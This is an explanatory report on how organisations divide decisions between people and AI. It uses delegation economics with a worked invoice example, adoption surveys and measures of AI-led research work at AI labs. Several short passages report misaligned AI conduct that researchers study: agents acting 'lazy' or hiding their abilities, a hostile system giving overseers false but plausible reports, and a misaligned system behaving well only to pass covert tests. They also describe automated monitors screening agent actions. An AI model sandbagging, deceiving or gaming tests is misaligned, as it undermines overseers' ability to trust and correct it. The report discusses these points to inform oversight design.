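# Delegating decisions from people to AI in organisations

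## Human-only, hybrid and AI-only decisions: the arrangements and basic terms

Delegating a decision to AI means letting a software system make some or all of a choice that binds an organisation, such as whom to interview, what price to charge or which bill to pay. Economists, lawyers and management researchers have built a large body of theory about when delegation works well, but nearly all of it assumes that the decision is delegated to a person. Firms now delegate the same decisions to AI systems, in whole or in part, and researchers disagree about how far they should go and how much of the older theory still applies.

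Suppose a packaging supplier bills a manufacturer €10,800 for goods priced at €10,000 in their contract, and says the extra €800 covers fuel costs. The contract allows "reasonable" surcharges but gives no figure. The manufacturer can pay in full, refuse to pay, or pay €10,000 and dispute the rest.

In a *human-only* decision, a person decides without AI. For example, a clerk in the accounts department reads the contract, rings the buyer who negotiated it, pays €10,000 and asks the supplier for proof of the fuel costs. In an *AI-only* decision, the AI system decides and no person reviews the individual case. The system compares the invoice with the contract, accepts the €800 surcharge and pays, and the finance director sees the surcharge only as part of a monthly total. In a *hybrid* decision, people and AI both shape the outcome. The system might recommend refusing the surcharge, and the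 clerk might overrule it, knowing that the factory is short of packaging.

### Authority, principals and agents

*Decision authority*, or a decision right, is the right to make a choice that binds the organisation. When the clerk approves €10,800, the manufacturer has agreed to pay it, even if the finance director would have preferred otherwise. *Formal authority* is the right to decide under the organisation's rules. *Real authority* is effective control over what the organisation ends up deciding, and it often lies with whoever has the information. Different parties can hold the two. Suppose the rules require the clerk to sign every mismatched invoice, and she receives three hundred a day, each with a recommendation from the AI system. If she signs them without reading them, the system holds the real authority even though she still has the formal authority.

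In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Dan Leiva, founder of the advisory firm CXAmplify, argues that companies promise a "human in the loop" as a formality, like asking people to sign a form that nobody reads. He wants companies to name a person who is responsible for the decision and can stop the process without being penalised. This is a consultant's opinion and he offers no measurements, but it describes the gap between formal and real authority well.

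*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for supply chains between authority, which determines the decisions an AI agent may make, and autonomy, which is how independently it makes them in practice. This is close to the distinction between formal and real authority, but autonomy depends on whether anyone else takes part in the decision, whereas real authority depends on whose view prevails. An AI system that only makes recommendations has little autonomy, but it has considerable real authority if the clerk always follows them.

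In economics, the *principal* is the person or firm that delegates a decision and bears its result, here the manufacturer. The *agent* is whoever decides or acts for the principal, here the clerk. The software industry also calls a kind of program an agent, so this report uses "AI agent" for the program. The clerk has her own preferences. She may want to clear her in-tray by five o'clock, and the quickest way to do that is to pay every surcharge in full. *Congruence* is how far the agent's preferred choice also benefits the principal. It is low if the firm rewards her for the number of invoices she clears, and higher if it rewards her for paying the right amounts.

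Even a diligent clerk will have trouble deciding which surcharges are "reasonable". An *incomplete contract* is an instruction or agreement that cannot specify what to do in every situation. The supply contract is incomplete, and so is the manufacturer's instruction to "approve reasonable surcharges", whether a clerk or an AI system receives it.

Economists who study AI also separate prediction from judgement in any choice. *Prediction* means estimating what will happen, such as how likely the supplier is to hold back the next delivery over the €800. *Judgement* means deciding how much each outcome is worth, such as whether a week without packaging is worse for the manufacturer than a reputation for paying whatever suppliers ask. In theory, a firm can hand the prediction to software and leave the judgement to people.

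### The stages of a decision

A decision can be divided into five stages: gathering information (the contract, the delivery note, current fuel prices), generating options, choosing among them, executing the choice by releasing the money, and reviewing afterwards whether it was right. The manufacturer can delegate each stage separately. If each stage goes wholly to the clerk or wholly to the AI system, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to divide the work, and 30 of them involve both. A few of these 30 are hybrid in name only. For example, if the system does everything except type in the bank transfer, the decision is still AI-only. Most are real mixtures, however, so an outsider learns very little from the word "hybrid" alone about who controls the outcome.

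Programmers already split the stages in this way. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming tool Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions (what to do) and Claude made most of the execution decisions (how to do it). The more expertise someone had in the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Anthropic was studying its own product, and tests quickly expose bad work in programming, so the pattern may not hold in other fields, such as accounting.

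The early stages of a decision matter because they can limit the later choice. If the AI system offers the clerk "pay in full" and "refuse" but leaves out part payment, it has settled much of the question before she chooses. Schrage and Kiron, in an article on the website of the IT services company TCS, argue that firms do better when AI generates a set of good options than when it puts forward a single best answer, and that this pushes firms to redesign decision rights and accountability. The claim about results rests on their own research and needs independent support. The point about decision rights doesn't depend on that claim, because whoever selects the options has some of the real authority over the decision.

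### Delegation, sequence and aggregation

In *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019) sorted the arrangements into three structures: full delegation to AI, sequences in which either people or AI act first, and aggregation of human and AI decisions. In their framework, the structure that suits a decision depends on five factors, including how quickly it must be made and how many alternatives there are.

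In an AI-only decision, also called full delegation, the AI decides alone. Leiva gives the example of package routing at delivery companies, where an AI agent can apply specific rules and nobody needs to look at each parcel.

In a *sequential hybrid*, one party screens or recommends and the other then decides. Either the person or the AI can go first. Cognizant, an IT services company, uses the AI-to-human order for some of its internal processes. Its chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, told TechTarget that a person must sign off on the transactions an AI agent initiates, on criteria such as legal review, regulation or ethics, and that the company designs this approval step into the agent. In the human-to-AI order, a person narrows the options and the system makes the final choice. Inventory replenishment can work this way. In the pattern that Trumpler and colleagues describe, planners set the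 constraints and supervise, and the AI agent plans and acts within them. For the invoice, the clerk might rule out refusal because the factory needs packaging, and let the system choose between the two remaining options.

An *aggregated decision* combines separate judgements by people and AI using a rule such as voting or averaging. A bank could have a credit officer and a model each estimate the chance that a borrower defaults, and lend if the average falls below a set limit. In the manufacturer's case, the clerk and the system might independently arrive at €10,000 and €10,800, and the firm would pay the average, €10,400. Nobody makes the final decision on an individual case, because the result follows from the rule, so the manager who chose the weights has the real authority.

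These three structures describe how one decision gets made. An organisation with thousands of similar cases can also use *selective automation*, in which AI decides the cases where it is reliable enough and people decide the rest. In Leiva's second example, an AI agent handles shipping returns and flags the exceptions for a person. Hodjat describes a similar shift at Cognizant from "human in the loop", where a person approves each transaction, to "human on the loop", where AI agents decide more on their own and people step in when something looks out of scope. In many cases another AI agent judges what is out of scope, and so determines which decisions a person sees.

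A few more terms describe how well such combinations work. Suppose the clerk alone handles 80 invoices in 100 correctly and the AI system alone handles 90. If together they handle 85, they do better than the clerk alone but worse than the system alone, and researchers call this *augmentation*. If they handle 93, they outperform both the clerk alone and the system alone, which is *synergy*. A combination can perform worse than hoped because people check less carefully when an AI system is also checking (*effort crowd-out*), as when the clerk skims the contract because she knows the software has read it. It can also do so because people accept the system's recommendation without checking it enough (*automation bias*), as when she approves a recommendation even though the contract contradicts it.

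### From scoring cases to carrying out tasks

The older kind of AI system scores cases. For example, it takes in an invoice and returns a 0.87 probability of an error, and a person or a fixed rule turns that number into an action. The system contributes to only one stage of the decision, and the firm knows the form of the output in advance.

An AI agent carries out the task. The consulting firm McKinsey defines AI agents in its surveys as systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose models) that act in the real world and can plan and execute several steps of a workflow on their own. An agent told to "clear this mismatch" might look up the contract, write to the supplier for fuel receipts, compare them with market prices, release a payment and file a note explaining why. That instruction involves a dozen smaller decisions that nobody listed beforehand, such as whether to write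 to the supplier at all, what tone to use and how many days to wait for an answer. The instruction was also incomplete when the clerk received it, but she could ask a colleague, and she knew which mistakes would embarrass the firm.

Trumpler and colleagues describe the change in five levels, adapted from earlier frameworks. At the lowest level, the AI agent takes primary responsibility only for execution. At higher levels it also forms the tasks, then breaks the goal into parts, and at the top two levels it interprets what the goal means. A person owns the goal at every level. The scoring system barely reaches the bottom of this scale, while the AI agent that works out for itself what "clear this mismatch" requires is near the top.

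More autonomy did not reliably bring better results when the measure was tested in the beer distribution game, a classic simulation of a supply chain, and its link with costs was weak. Companies upstream, nearer the factory, gained from more autonomous agents, while companies downstream, nearer the customer, lost. Although this was a simulation, it suggests that where a decision is made in the organisation matters as well as the quality of the software.

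Some firms already use such systems to deal with suppliers. Trumpler and colleagues cite Pactum AI, whose agents automate large numbers of smaller supplier negotiations for companies such as Walmart. AI can also handle longer tasks than before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. A person who approves the result of such a long task approves many choices at once, most of which they never saw.

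### How much organisations delegate now

The broadest recent figures come from a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted between 4 May and 8 June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at about 22 percent. The shares for individual functions are much lower. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12 percent of respondents across organisations of all sizes reported scaled agents in IT, 11 percent in knowledge management and 3 percent in manufacturing.

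These are self-reports from employees and executives about using a tool. McKinsey did not count decisions, so a company whose AI agents draft replies for a person to send counts the same as one whose AI agents pay invoices.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, gives a much finer measure of a single organisation, tracking how much of the company's own AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent, doing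 large chunks under close human direction. None of the work reached AL5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes as finding a problem, working out what to do about it, and building, testing and deploying the solution without human involvement.

The result calls for caution because Claude models assessed Claude's own share of the work, and because an AI laboratory is a highly unusual employer. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes how Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI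 to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

Anthropic's figures on oversight are better evidence of who holds authority than the 26 percent is. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before execution and, in a sample of more than a billion agent decisions, blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reached a person. The researcher who set a task may well inspect the result, but at this volume people cannot review each small decision along the way, and a task that counts as hybrid can contain thousands of AI-only decisions.

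In November, METR followed with an outside assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on internal data and staff interviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's researchers told METR that they work mainly with AI assistance and that fully autonomous contributions do not yet drive the research, though METR saw signs that these would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised the finding in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR nonetheless estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up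 to AI. If that is right, AI can change an organisation's results a great deal while people keep most of the formal authority. Outsiders cannot verify much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, as of October 2026, the company's AI agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, up from 23 percent in March. The rate varied widely with the work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. This is the company's own estimate of what the agents can finish, and it doesn't show what OpenAI allows them to decide. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) warned that the existing data, mostly from capability tests, may not reflect how much automation actually takes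 place, and proposed tracking measures such as the capital share of research spending. Of all these measurements, only Anthropic's study of Claude Code sorted decisions by who made them, and it covered interactive programming sessions, in which a person gives the instructions. None of the figures shows what share of an organisation's decisions are AI-only.

### Five views of who should decide

Five views compete over how to divide authority between people and AI, and over which theory explains the division.

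- The economics of delegation already covers AI, because a firm that hands over a decision faces the same trade-off between better information and weaker control whoever receives it.
- Each decision should go to whichever of the two, person or AI system, decides it better.
- Organisations should combine human and AI judgements by design, since each can catch errors that the other makes.
- People must keep the final decision, at least where someone has to answer for it.
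- AI systems differ so much from human agents that delegating to them needs a new theory.

Four questions of fact divide them:

- Do people and AI together decide better than the better of the two alone?
- How do people delegate to AI in practice, and how well do they check what it does?
- Does an AI system behave like the agent in delegation theory, with something like interests of its own and a response to incentives?
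- What happens to an organisation's skills and knowledge after years of delegating?

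## The view that the economics of delegation already covers AI

On this view, a firm that delegates to an AI system trades control for information, just as it does when it delegates to a person. Economists' models of that trade include the probability that the agent knows the right answer, how closely the agent's preferences match the firm's, and the agent's cost of effort. Nothing in the models requires the agent to be human. Replacing a person with software changes the values of these quantities and may change which arrangement is best, but the firm can use the same method to find it.

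The claim doesn't depend on AI systems resembling people. If a system pays €200 too much on every invoice, the manufacturer loses €200 each time, whether the cause is a wish to please suppliers or a flaw in the training data. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026), a study of taxation, describes an AI agent that ranks options by its estimate of the user's welfare plus a term for anything else it favours, such as the aims of the platform that runs it. If the estimate is accurate and the extra term is zero, the agent chooses what the user would have chosen. Otherwise, the agent is imperfectly congruent with the user, a problem economists have studied for decades.

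### Setting limits or asking for advice

Much of this work starts from Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). In his framework, as the annotated reading list *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025) explains, the principal chooses a set of permitted actions, and the agent, who alone observes the circumstances, picks one. A spending limit is a simple example of such a set.

Suppose the surcharge the manufacturer should pay is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €1,000. The clerk can work out the exact amount, but she would rather pay €200 more to avoid arguments with suppliers. Suppose also that the firm's loss grows with the square of the error, so one large mistake is worse than several small ones. The best limit is a ceiling of €800. The clerk still overpays by €200 when the right amount is below €600, but when it is above €600 she pays €800, which is the average right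 amount in those cases.

An AI system with the same €200 tilt, perhaps because it learned from invoices that generous clerks had approved, should have the same ceiling. If better training cut the tilt to €50, the ceiling should rise to €950. Economists call this the Ally Principle: an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's should have more freedom. Under the related Uncertainty Principle, a principal who knows less about the circumstances should allow more freedom. Neither principle always holds. In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) found that when the number of possible circumstances is limited, small improvements in the preferences of an agent with intermediate bias don't bring more freedom, and that the principal may even prefer a less expert agent. A firm that buys a slightly better-aligned system therefore can't assume that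 it should loosen the limits.

The firm could also keep the decision and ask the clerk for advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares the two and finds that the principal should delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty, because advice loses information. If the clerk reports a figure, the firm will suspect that she has added €200 and subtract it, so she will add €400. Under Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of strategic advice, the clerk in this example can credibly say only whether the right amount is above or below €100, and the firm pays €550 if she says above and €50 if she says below.

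| Arrangement | What the firm pays | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The firm decides alone | €500 every time | €289 |
| The firm asks for advice and decides | €50 or €550 | €247 |
| The clerk decides freely | The right amount plus €200 | €200 |
| The clerk decides up to a ceiling | The right amount plus €200, at most €800 | €171 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. If the clerk wanted to overpay by more than about €289, letting her decide freely would be worse than deciding without her help.

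Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An agent who expects a veto shapes the proposal to get it accepted, so it reflects less of what the agent knows. Applied to AI, this is an argument against the common practice of having a person approve each transaction an AI agent starts, as Cognizant does for some processes.

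However, the argument holds only if the agent changes its advice according to how the firm will use it. If an AI system always adds €200 and doesn't react when the firm corrects for it, the firm can subtract €200 from every recommendation and pay exactly the right amount, which is better than any arrangement in the table. The firm then does better by taking the system's advice than by delegating to it, the opposite of Dessein's result for people. If the system adjusts its reports to offset the correction, Dessein's ranking applies again. The theory covers both cases, but the firm has to know which one it faces.

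An agent may also choose what to find out. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an article in the *American Economic Review*, studies an expert who can learn about the decision-maker's ideal action, their own, or both. An expert who is given the decision learns only about their own ideal action. A firm that delegates a decision to an AI agent that does its own research also delegates the choice of what to look up.

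### Formal and real authority when one party is software

Holmström and Dessein assume that the agent is well informed. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, asked how authority affects the effort people put into becoming informed. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each spend effort looking into a set of possible projects, and each learns either what all the projects are worth or nothing. If the boss has formal authority and learns what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite. If she learns nothing, she accepts the subordinate's proposal because she might do worse by choosing blindly, and the subordinate then has real authority.

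In this model, rubber-stamping is therefore a sensible response to ignorance, and overload makes it more common, as with the clerk who gets three hundred invoices a day. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same argument to AI systems that propose the options and describe the trade-offs between them.

Aghion and Tirole found that this loss of control has an advantage when the subordinate is human. A subordinate whose boss rarely overrules them has more reason to look for good projects. Handing over formal authority strengthens this incentive, since the boss can no longer overrule the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole also point out that people value having a say, so a firm can offer authority in place of some wages.

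Both reasons for delegating disappear if the subordinate is software that works equally well regardless of who can overrule it. Suppose the AI system finds the answer with probability e and the reviewer with probability E, and that the best project is worth B to the firm and the project the system prefers is worth αB. In the model, the firm gains eE(1 − α)B by keeping formal authority, because the two parties disagree only when both know the answer. This gain is never negative, so the firm should never give up the right to overrule such a system, but the gain can be very small. With e = 0.9, α = 0.8 and B = 1, a reviewer who knows the answer half the time adds 0.09 to the firm's payoff. A reviewer who knows it one time in a hundred adds 0.0018, which probably won't cover her salary.

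Aghion and Tirole also analysed an arrangement between full approval and full delegation, in which the agent acts first and the boss reverses the action only if the loss is large enough to justify stepping in. This closely resembles Cognizant's "human on the loop" arrangement. Their model supports using it when even the worst mistakes are practical to reverse. For example, it is better suited to a payment that the bank can recall than to an email that the supplier has already read.

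### The Athey–Bryan–Gans model

AI can also take the boss's place in the model. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, assume that an AI system investigates on the firm's behalf. The human agent still has her own preferences and needs a reason to make an effort. The firm has to decide whether she or the AI system should have the final say.

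In the invoice example, the possible responses to a supplier play the part of projects. Four payoffs matter:

- The clerk's favourite response is worth αB to the firm and b to her.
- The firm's favourite response is worth B to the firm and βb to her.
- Bad responses cost both of them so much that neither would choose at random.
- A neutral response, such as leaving the invoice for later, is worth zero to both.

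The numbers α and β measure congruence and lie between 0 and 1. Nobody knows at the start which response is which. The clerk chooses an effort level e, which is also her probability of finding out, and effort costs her g(e). The AI system finds out with probability E, its reliability, at no extra cost.

Events take place in this order:

1. The firm gives the final decision to the clerk or to the AI system.
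2. The clerk chooses how hard to work.
3. The party without authority reports what it has learned, and the other party can verify the report.
4. The party with authority chooses.

If the clerk has authority, she picks her favourite when she knows it, and otherwise follows the AI system's suggestion if there is one. The firm's expected payoff is then eαB + (1 − e)EB. If the AI system has authority, it picks the firm's favourite when it has identified that option, and otherwise follows the clerk's suggestion if there is one. The firm's expected payoff is then EB + (1 − E)eαB.

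The clerk increases her effort until the burden of a little more equals its benefit to her. When she has authority, success gets her b instead of the Eβb she could expect from relying on the AI system, so the extra benefit of effort is (1 − Eβ)b. When the AI system has authority, her work counts only if the system has failed, so the extra benefit is (1 − E)b. Since β is at most 1, she never works harder under AI authority than under her own. In both cases she works less as the AI system improves, which Athey and colleagues describe as falling "asleep at the wheel".

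With B = 1, who should decide depends on how much her effort is worth to the firm. Each unit is worth α(1 − E) under AI authority and α − E under her own, because her success then sometimes displaces a better choice by the AI system. Her effort is worth more per unit under AI authority, but she supplies less of it. If a is her effort under AI authority and h is her effort under her own, the AI system should decide when aα(1 − E) ≥ h(α − E). When E ≥ α, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the AI system should decide however hard she would have worked.

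In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, Athey explains that a firm might leave people in charge of decisions AI would make better, because "that motivates them to pay attention." *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) compares the problem with scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising AI systems that outperform the people who check them. A person who has stopped learning about the cases can't supervise the system either.

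### A worked example

Let the cost of effort be e²/2, with b = B = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.5. The clerk's effort is then 1 − 0.5E under her own authority and 1 − E under AI authority.

| AI reliability E | Who decides | Clerk's effort | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Clerk | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | Clerk | 0.85 | 0.725 |
| 0.3 | AI | 0.70 | 0.692 |
| 0.7 | Clerk | 0.65 | 0.765 |
| 0.7 | AI | 0.30 | 0.772 |

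The AI system should decide when it is strong (E above 2/3), and the clerk should decide otherwise. More surprisingly, the firm would be better off without either system, because AI raises its payoff above 0.8 only when E exceeds 0.75. A system that finds the right answer 70 percent of the time, costs nothing and always acts in the firm's interest still lowers the firm's payoff, because the clerk cuts her effort by more than the system makes up for.

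This strong result depends on the cost function. When effort costs e²/2, the unaided clerk chooses e = 1 and never fails, so a weak AI system has no mistakes to correct. Athey and colleagues first assume that the marginal cost of effort becomes infinite as success becomes certain, which would rule out such a clerk, but their own numerical illustration uses e²/2. If effort costs twice as much, e², she succeeds half the time without AI and the firm gets 0.4. Adding the system with E = 0.3 raises this to 0.5125 if she has authority and to 0.496 if the AI system has it. With this cost function, better AI helps at every level of reliability.

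The choice of who decides is less sensitive to the cost of effort. Doubling that cost halves the clerk's effort under both arrangements, so the better choice still changes at E = 2/3. For costs proportional to e², and with the same α and β, weak AI lowers the firm's payoff only if the unaided clerk would succeed more than about 71 percent of the time. A firm could check its clerks' success rate before buying anything. The warning about weak AI applies to experienced staff who already get most cases right, and much less to a struggling department.

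Whether the clerk has a reason to help improve the system also depends on how good it already is. Under AI authority, she gains from a more reliable system only if β, which is 0.5 here, is greater than her own chance of finding the answer. At E = 0.3 her chance is 0.7, so she has a reason to withhold facts that would improve the system. At E = 0.7 her chance is 0.3, so she has a reason to share them. Aghion and Tirole derived the same condition for a subordinate deciding whether to give a boss useful information. A firm that puts a weak system in charge may therefore struggle to get the knowledge needed to improve it.

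The working paper of January 2020 also gives a general formula for costs of the form e^(1+γ)/(1+γ), but the formula is wrong. Under it, the AI system decides if (1 − E)/(1 − E/α) is at least ((1 − E)/(1 − βE))^γ. When E is less than α, the first expression is never below 1 and the second never exceeds 1, so the AI system would always decide, which contradicts the example at E = 0.3. The paper's own effort equations give ((1 − βE)/(1 − E))^(1/γ) for the second expression. This correction also reverses the paper's conclusion that AI authority is more attractive when γ is not too high. When γ is high, the clerk's effort hardly responds to who is in charge, which makes AI authority more attractive. The paper's main conclusions, which also appear in the abstract of the version that Athey and colleagues published in *AEA Papers and Proceedings*, follow from the payoffs without the formula.

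### Four types of AI

Athey and colleagues distinguish four types, based on who decides and whether the firm wants the best AI system it can get.

| Type | Who decides | Does the firm want better AI? | When it suits the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement AI | AI | Yes | The system is highly reliable and unbiased |
| Augmentation AI | Person | Yes | The system is fairly weak, the person's aims are close to the firm's, and effort responds little to AI |
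| Unreliable AI | AI | No | The system is fairly strong, the person's aims differ from the firm's, and effort responds strongly |
| Antagonistic AI | Person | No, it prefers a biased system | The system is fairly weak, the person's aims are close to the firm's, and effort responds strongly |

Replacement and augmentation are familiar from discussions of automation. Under unreliable AI, the firm deliberately uses a less reliable system than it could, to keep people working on the cases the system misses. This is never the best choice in the worked example, where the cost is e²/2. The firm's payoff there first falls and then rises with reliability, so the firm should use either the best available system or none. A less reliable system can be the better choice if people abruptly stop trying once AI reaches a certain reliability, since the firm can then choose a system just below that level.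 *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) finds such a drop in effort in one version of its model, where workers keep up full effort while AI is unreliable and cut it suddenly when reliability passes a threshold, and productivity then falls.

Antagonistic AI makes suggestions that the clerk dislikes so that she looks harder for an answer of her own. In the example with effort cost e² and E = 0.3, if the system instead recommends a response worth 0.8 to the firm and almost nothing to her, the firm's payoff rises from 0.5125 to about 0.52. This tiny gain disappears if the response is worth as little as 0.1 to her. It also depends on the clerk reacting by working harder and not, for example, by complaining or resigning, neither of which is in the model.

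There is some evidence that AI crowds out effort. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. But a firm would also need to know how large the effect is among its own staff before it turned down a better system.

### The assumptions about the AI system

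The model assumes that effort is no burden to the AI system, that the system picks the firm's preferred project whenever it can identify that project, that everyone knows how reliable the system is, and that the other party can verify its reports. Newer models relax these assumptions while keeping the economic method. This supports the view that delegation theory can cover AI, but the advice depends on which assumptions hold, so a firm has to check them against its own system.

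*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that AI agents sometimes act "lazy" or hide what they can do to avoid pursuing a user's goal. If this is common, the AI system's reliability is not fixed, and the firm has to motivate the AI as well as the person.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) drops the assumptions that the AI system shares the firm's aims and that others can verify its reports. In its main example, a treatment works for 40 percent of patients. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, treating someone who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The person in charge gives the AI system a new piece of information that divides patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent, and asks the system how this information relates to the need for treatment.

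In the best case, the 40 percent group consists of exactly the people who need treatment, the AI system reports this, and the average payoff is 0.4. In the worst case, the same people need treatment, but the AI system reports that two thirds of the 60 percent group need it and nobody in the 40 percent group does. Two thirds of 60 is 40, so the false report is consistent with everything the person already knows. She treats the whole 60 percent group, none of whom need it, and the average payoff is −0.6.

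Since she can't check the report, her only protection is to limit how many patients it can affect. If 25 percent of patients need treatment and the new information separates 1 percent from the rest, a hostile system can cause at most 1 percent to be treated wrongly. Fudenberg and Liang conclude that she should reveal information that identifies rare groups with a high need for treatment and treat everyone else alike. The manufacturer could similarly let an AI system pick out a few invoices as overcharges and pay the rest by a standing rule. This is Holmström's idea of delegation within limits, with the limits placed on the information the agent has. The worst case is very pessimistic because it assumes a system that has accurate information and uses it to do as much damage as possible, so the result is best read as a bound on the harm.

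They also describe a model by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which the firm tests the AI system repeatedly without revealing which tasks are tests. If there are enough tests and the system can't fully remember earlier ones, a misaligned system either slips up or behaves well to avoid detection. Repeated testing can replace some of the limits on information if the firm can make the tests look real.

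*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) also drops the assumption of known reliability. Its principal has only beliefs about how accurate the AI system is, how well its values match her own and what it can do. She needs near-perfect alignment to delegate every kind of decision to the system, but moderate misalignment is acceptable for a particular kind of decision if the system is accurate enough or can do things that she can't. The same system might therefore be suitable for decisions about fuel surcharges but not for an open instruction such as "manage our suppliers".

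### Wages and the clerk's effort

Athey and colleagues, like Aghion and Tirole in their basic model, leave out pay as a way of motivating the human agent. An organisation could keep the better AI system and pay the inattentive clerk for accuracy, but *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows why this gets expensive. Workers in its model can submit the AI system's answer without looking at it, so if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping them working grows without limit as the AI system gets better.

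The more accurate the AI system, the larger the bonus needed to make it worthwhile for the clerk to check its work. Suppose checking an invoice takes effort that the clerk values at €1 and guarantees the right answer. If the system is right 90 percent of the time, checking raises her chance of a bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus for each correct invoice must be at least €10. If the system is right 99 percent of the time, checking raises her chance by only one point, and the bonus must be at least €100. The firm could instead reward something other than overall accuracy, such as catching errors it has planted among the invoices, but it would then have to make those errors convincing.

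Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, reach a related result for AI tools that make work easier. They assume that AI reduces the effort of acceptable work more than that of careful work. Suppose careful work costs an employee €30 worth of effort and always succeeds, careless work costs €10 and succeeds half the time, and success is worth €100 to the firm. The employee has no other job offer and gets paid only for success. The firm must pay €40 for success to make careful work worthwhile, because the extra €20 of effort raises the chance of payment from 50% to 100%. Its profit is then €60.

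If AI then reduces the cost of careful work to €29 and of careless work to €2, the required wage rises to €54, because slacking has become so easy, and the profit from careful work falls to €46. The firm does better by accepting careless work, which yields €50 on average and costs €2 in expected wages. Its profit drops from €60 to €48, and the employee's gain from the job drops from €10 to nothing. Both would prefer that the tool didn't exist, but the employee would still adopt it if she could choose. The authority to decide hasn't moved in this example, so a firm that considers only whether the person or the AI system should decide would miss the problem.

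Itoh and Morita (2025), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority Revisited*, also extend the analysis to what happens after the decision is made. In their model, the agent puts effort first into gathering information and then into carrying out the project. In the invoice case, the clerk who has to ring the supplier and defend a refusal may do so half-heartedly if the AI system made that decision over her objection.

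## The view that each decision should go to whichever decides it better

Other researchers focus on results and set incentives aside. If an AI system gets a certain kind of case right more often than the people who now decide it, the system should decide, and otherwise people should. The comparison has to rest on measured results for that kind of case, so the answer can differ from one invoice to the next. A general preference for people or for machines then leads to avoidable mistakes, such as a firm paying bills it should have disputed or a court releasing someone who goes on to kill.

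### From parole forecasts to bail decisions

The evidence dates back to at least 1928, when the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. He predicted who would succeed by counting favourable and unfavourable factors from a list of 21, such as age and previous offences. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly better than his method at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and left a sizeable share of the cases undecided. The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every one.

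Grove and Meehl later reviewed 136 studies, on outcomes ranging from psychiatric diagnoses to bankruptcies. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 64 of them and experts in 8, while the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. Grove and Meehl counted a difference as clear if it was at least as large as the difference between 60 and 50 percent correct. In most of the studies the experts had all the information used in the formula and more, and their experience made little difference. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which experts do better, but the eight studies in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common.

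These studies compare two methods over a whole set of cases. Grove and Meehl left out some studies in which experts could decline to predict, because skipping the hardest cases would have made the experts look more accurate than they were. That was fair to both methods, but a firm dividing up its decisions needs to know which cases people and AI should pass to each other.

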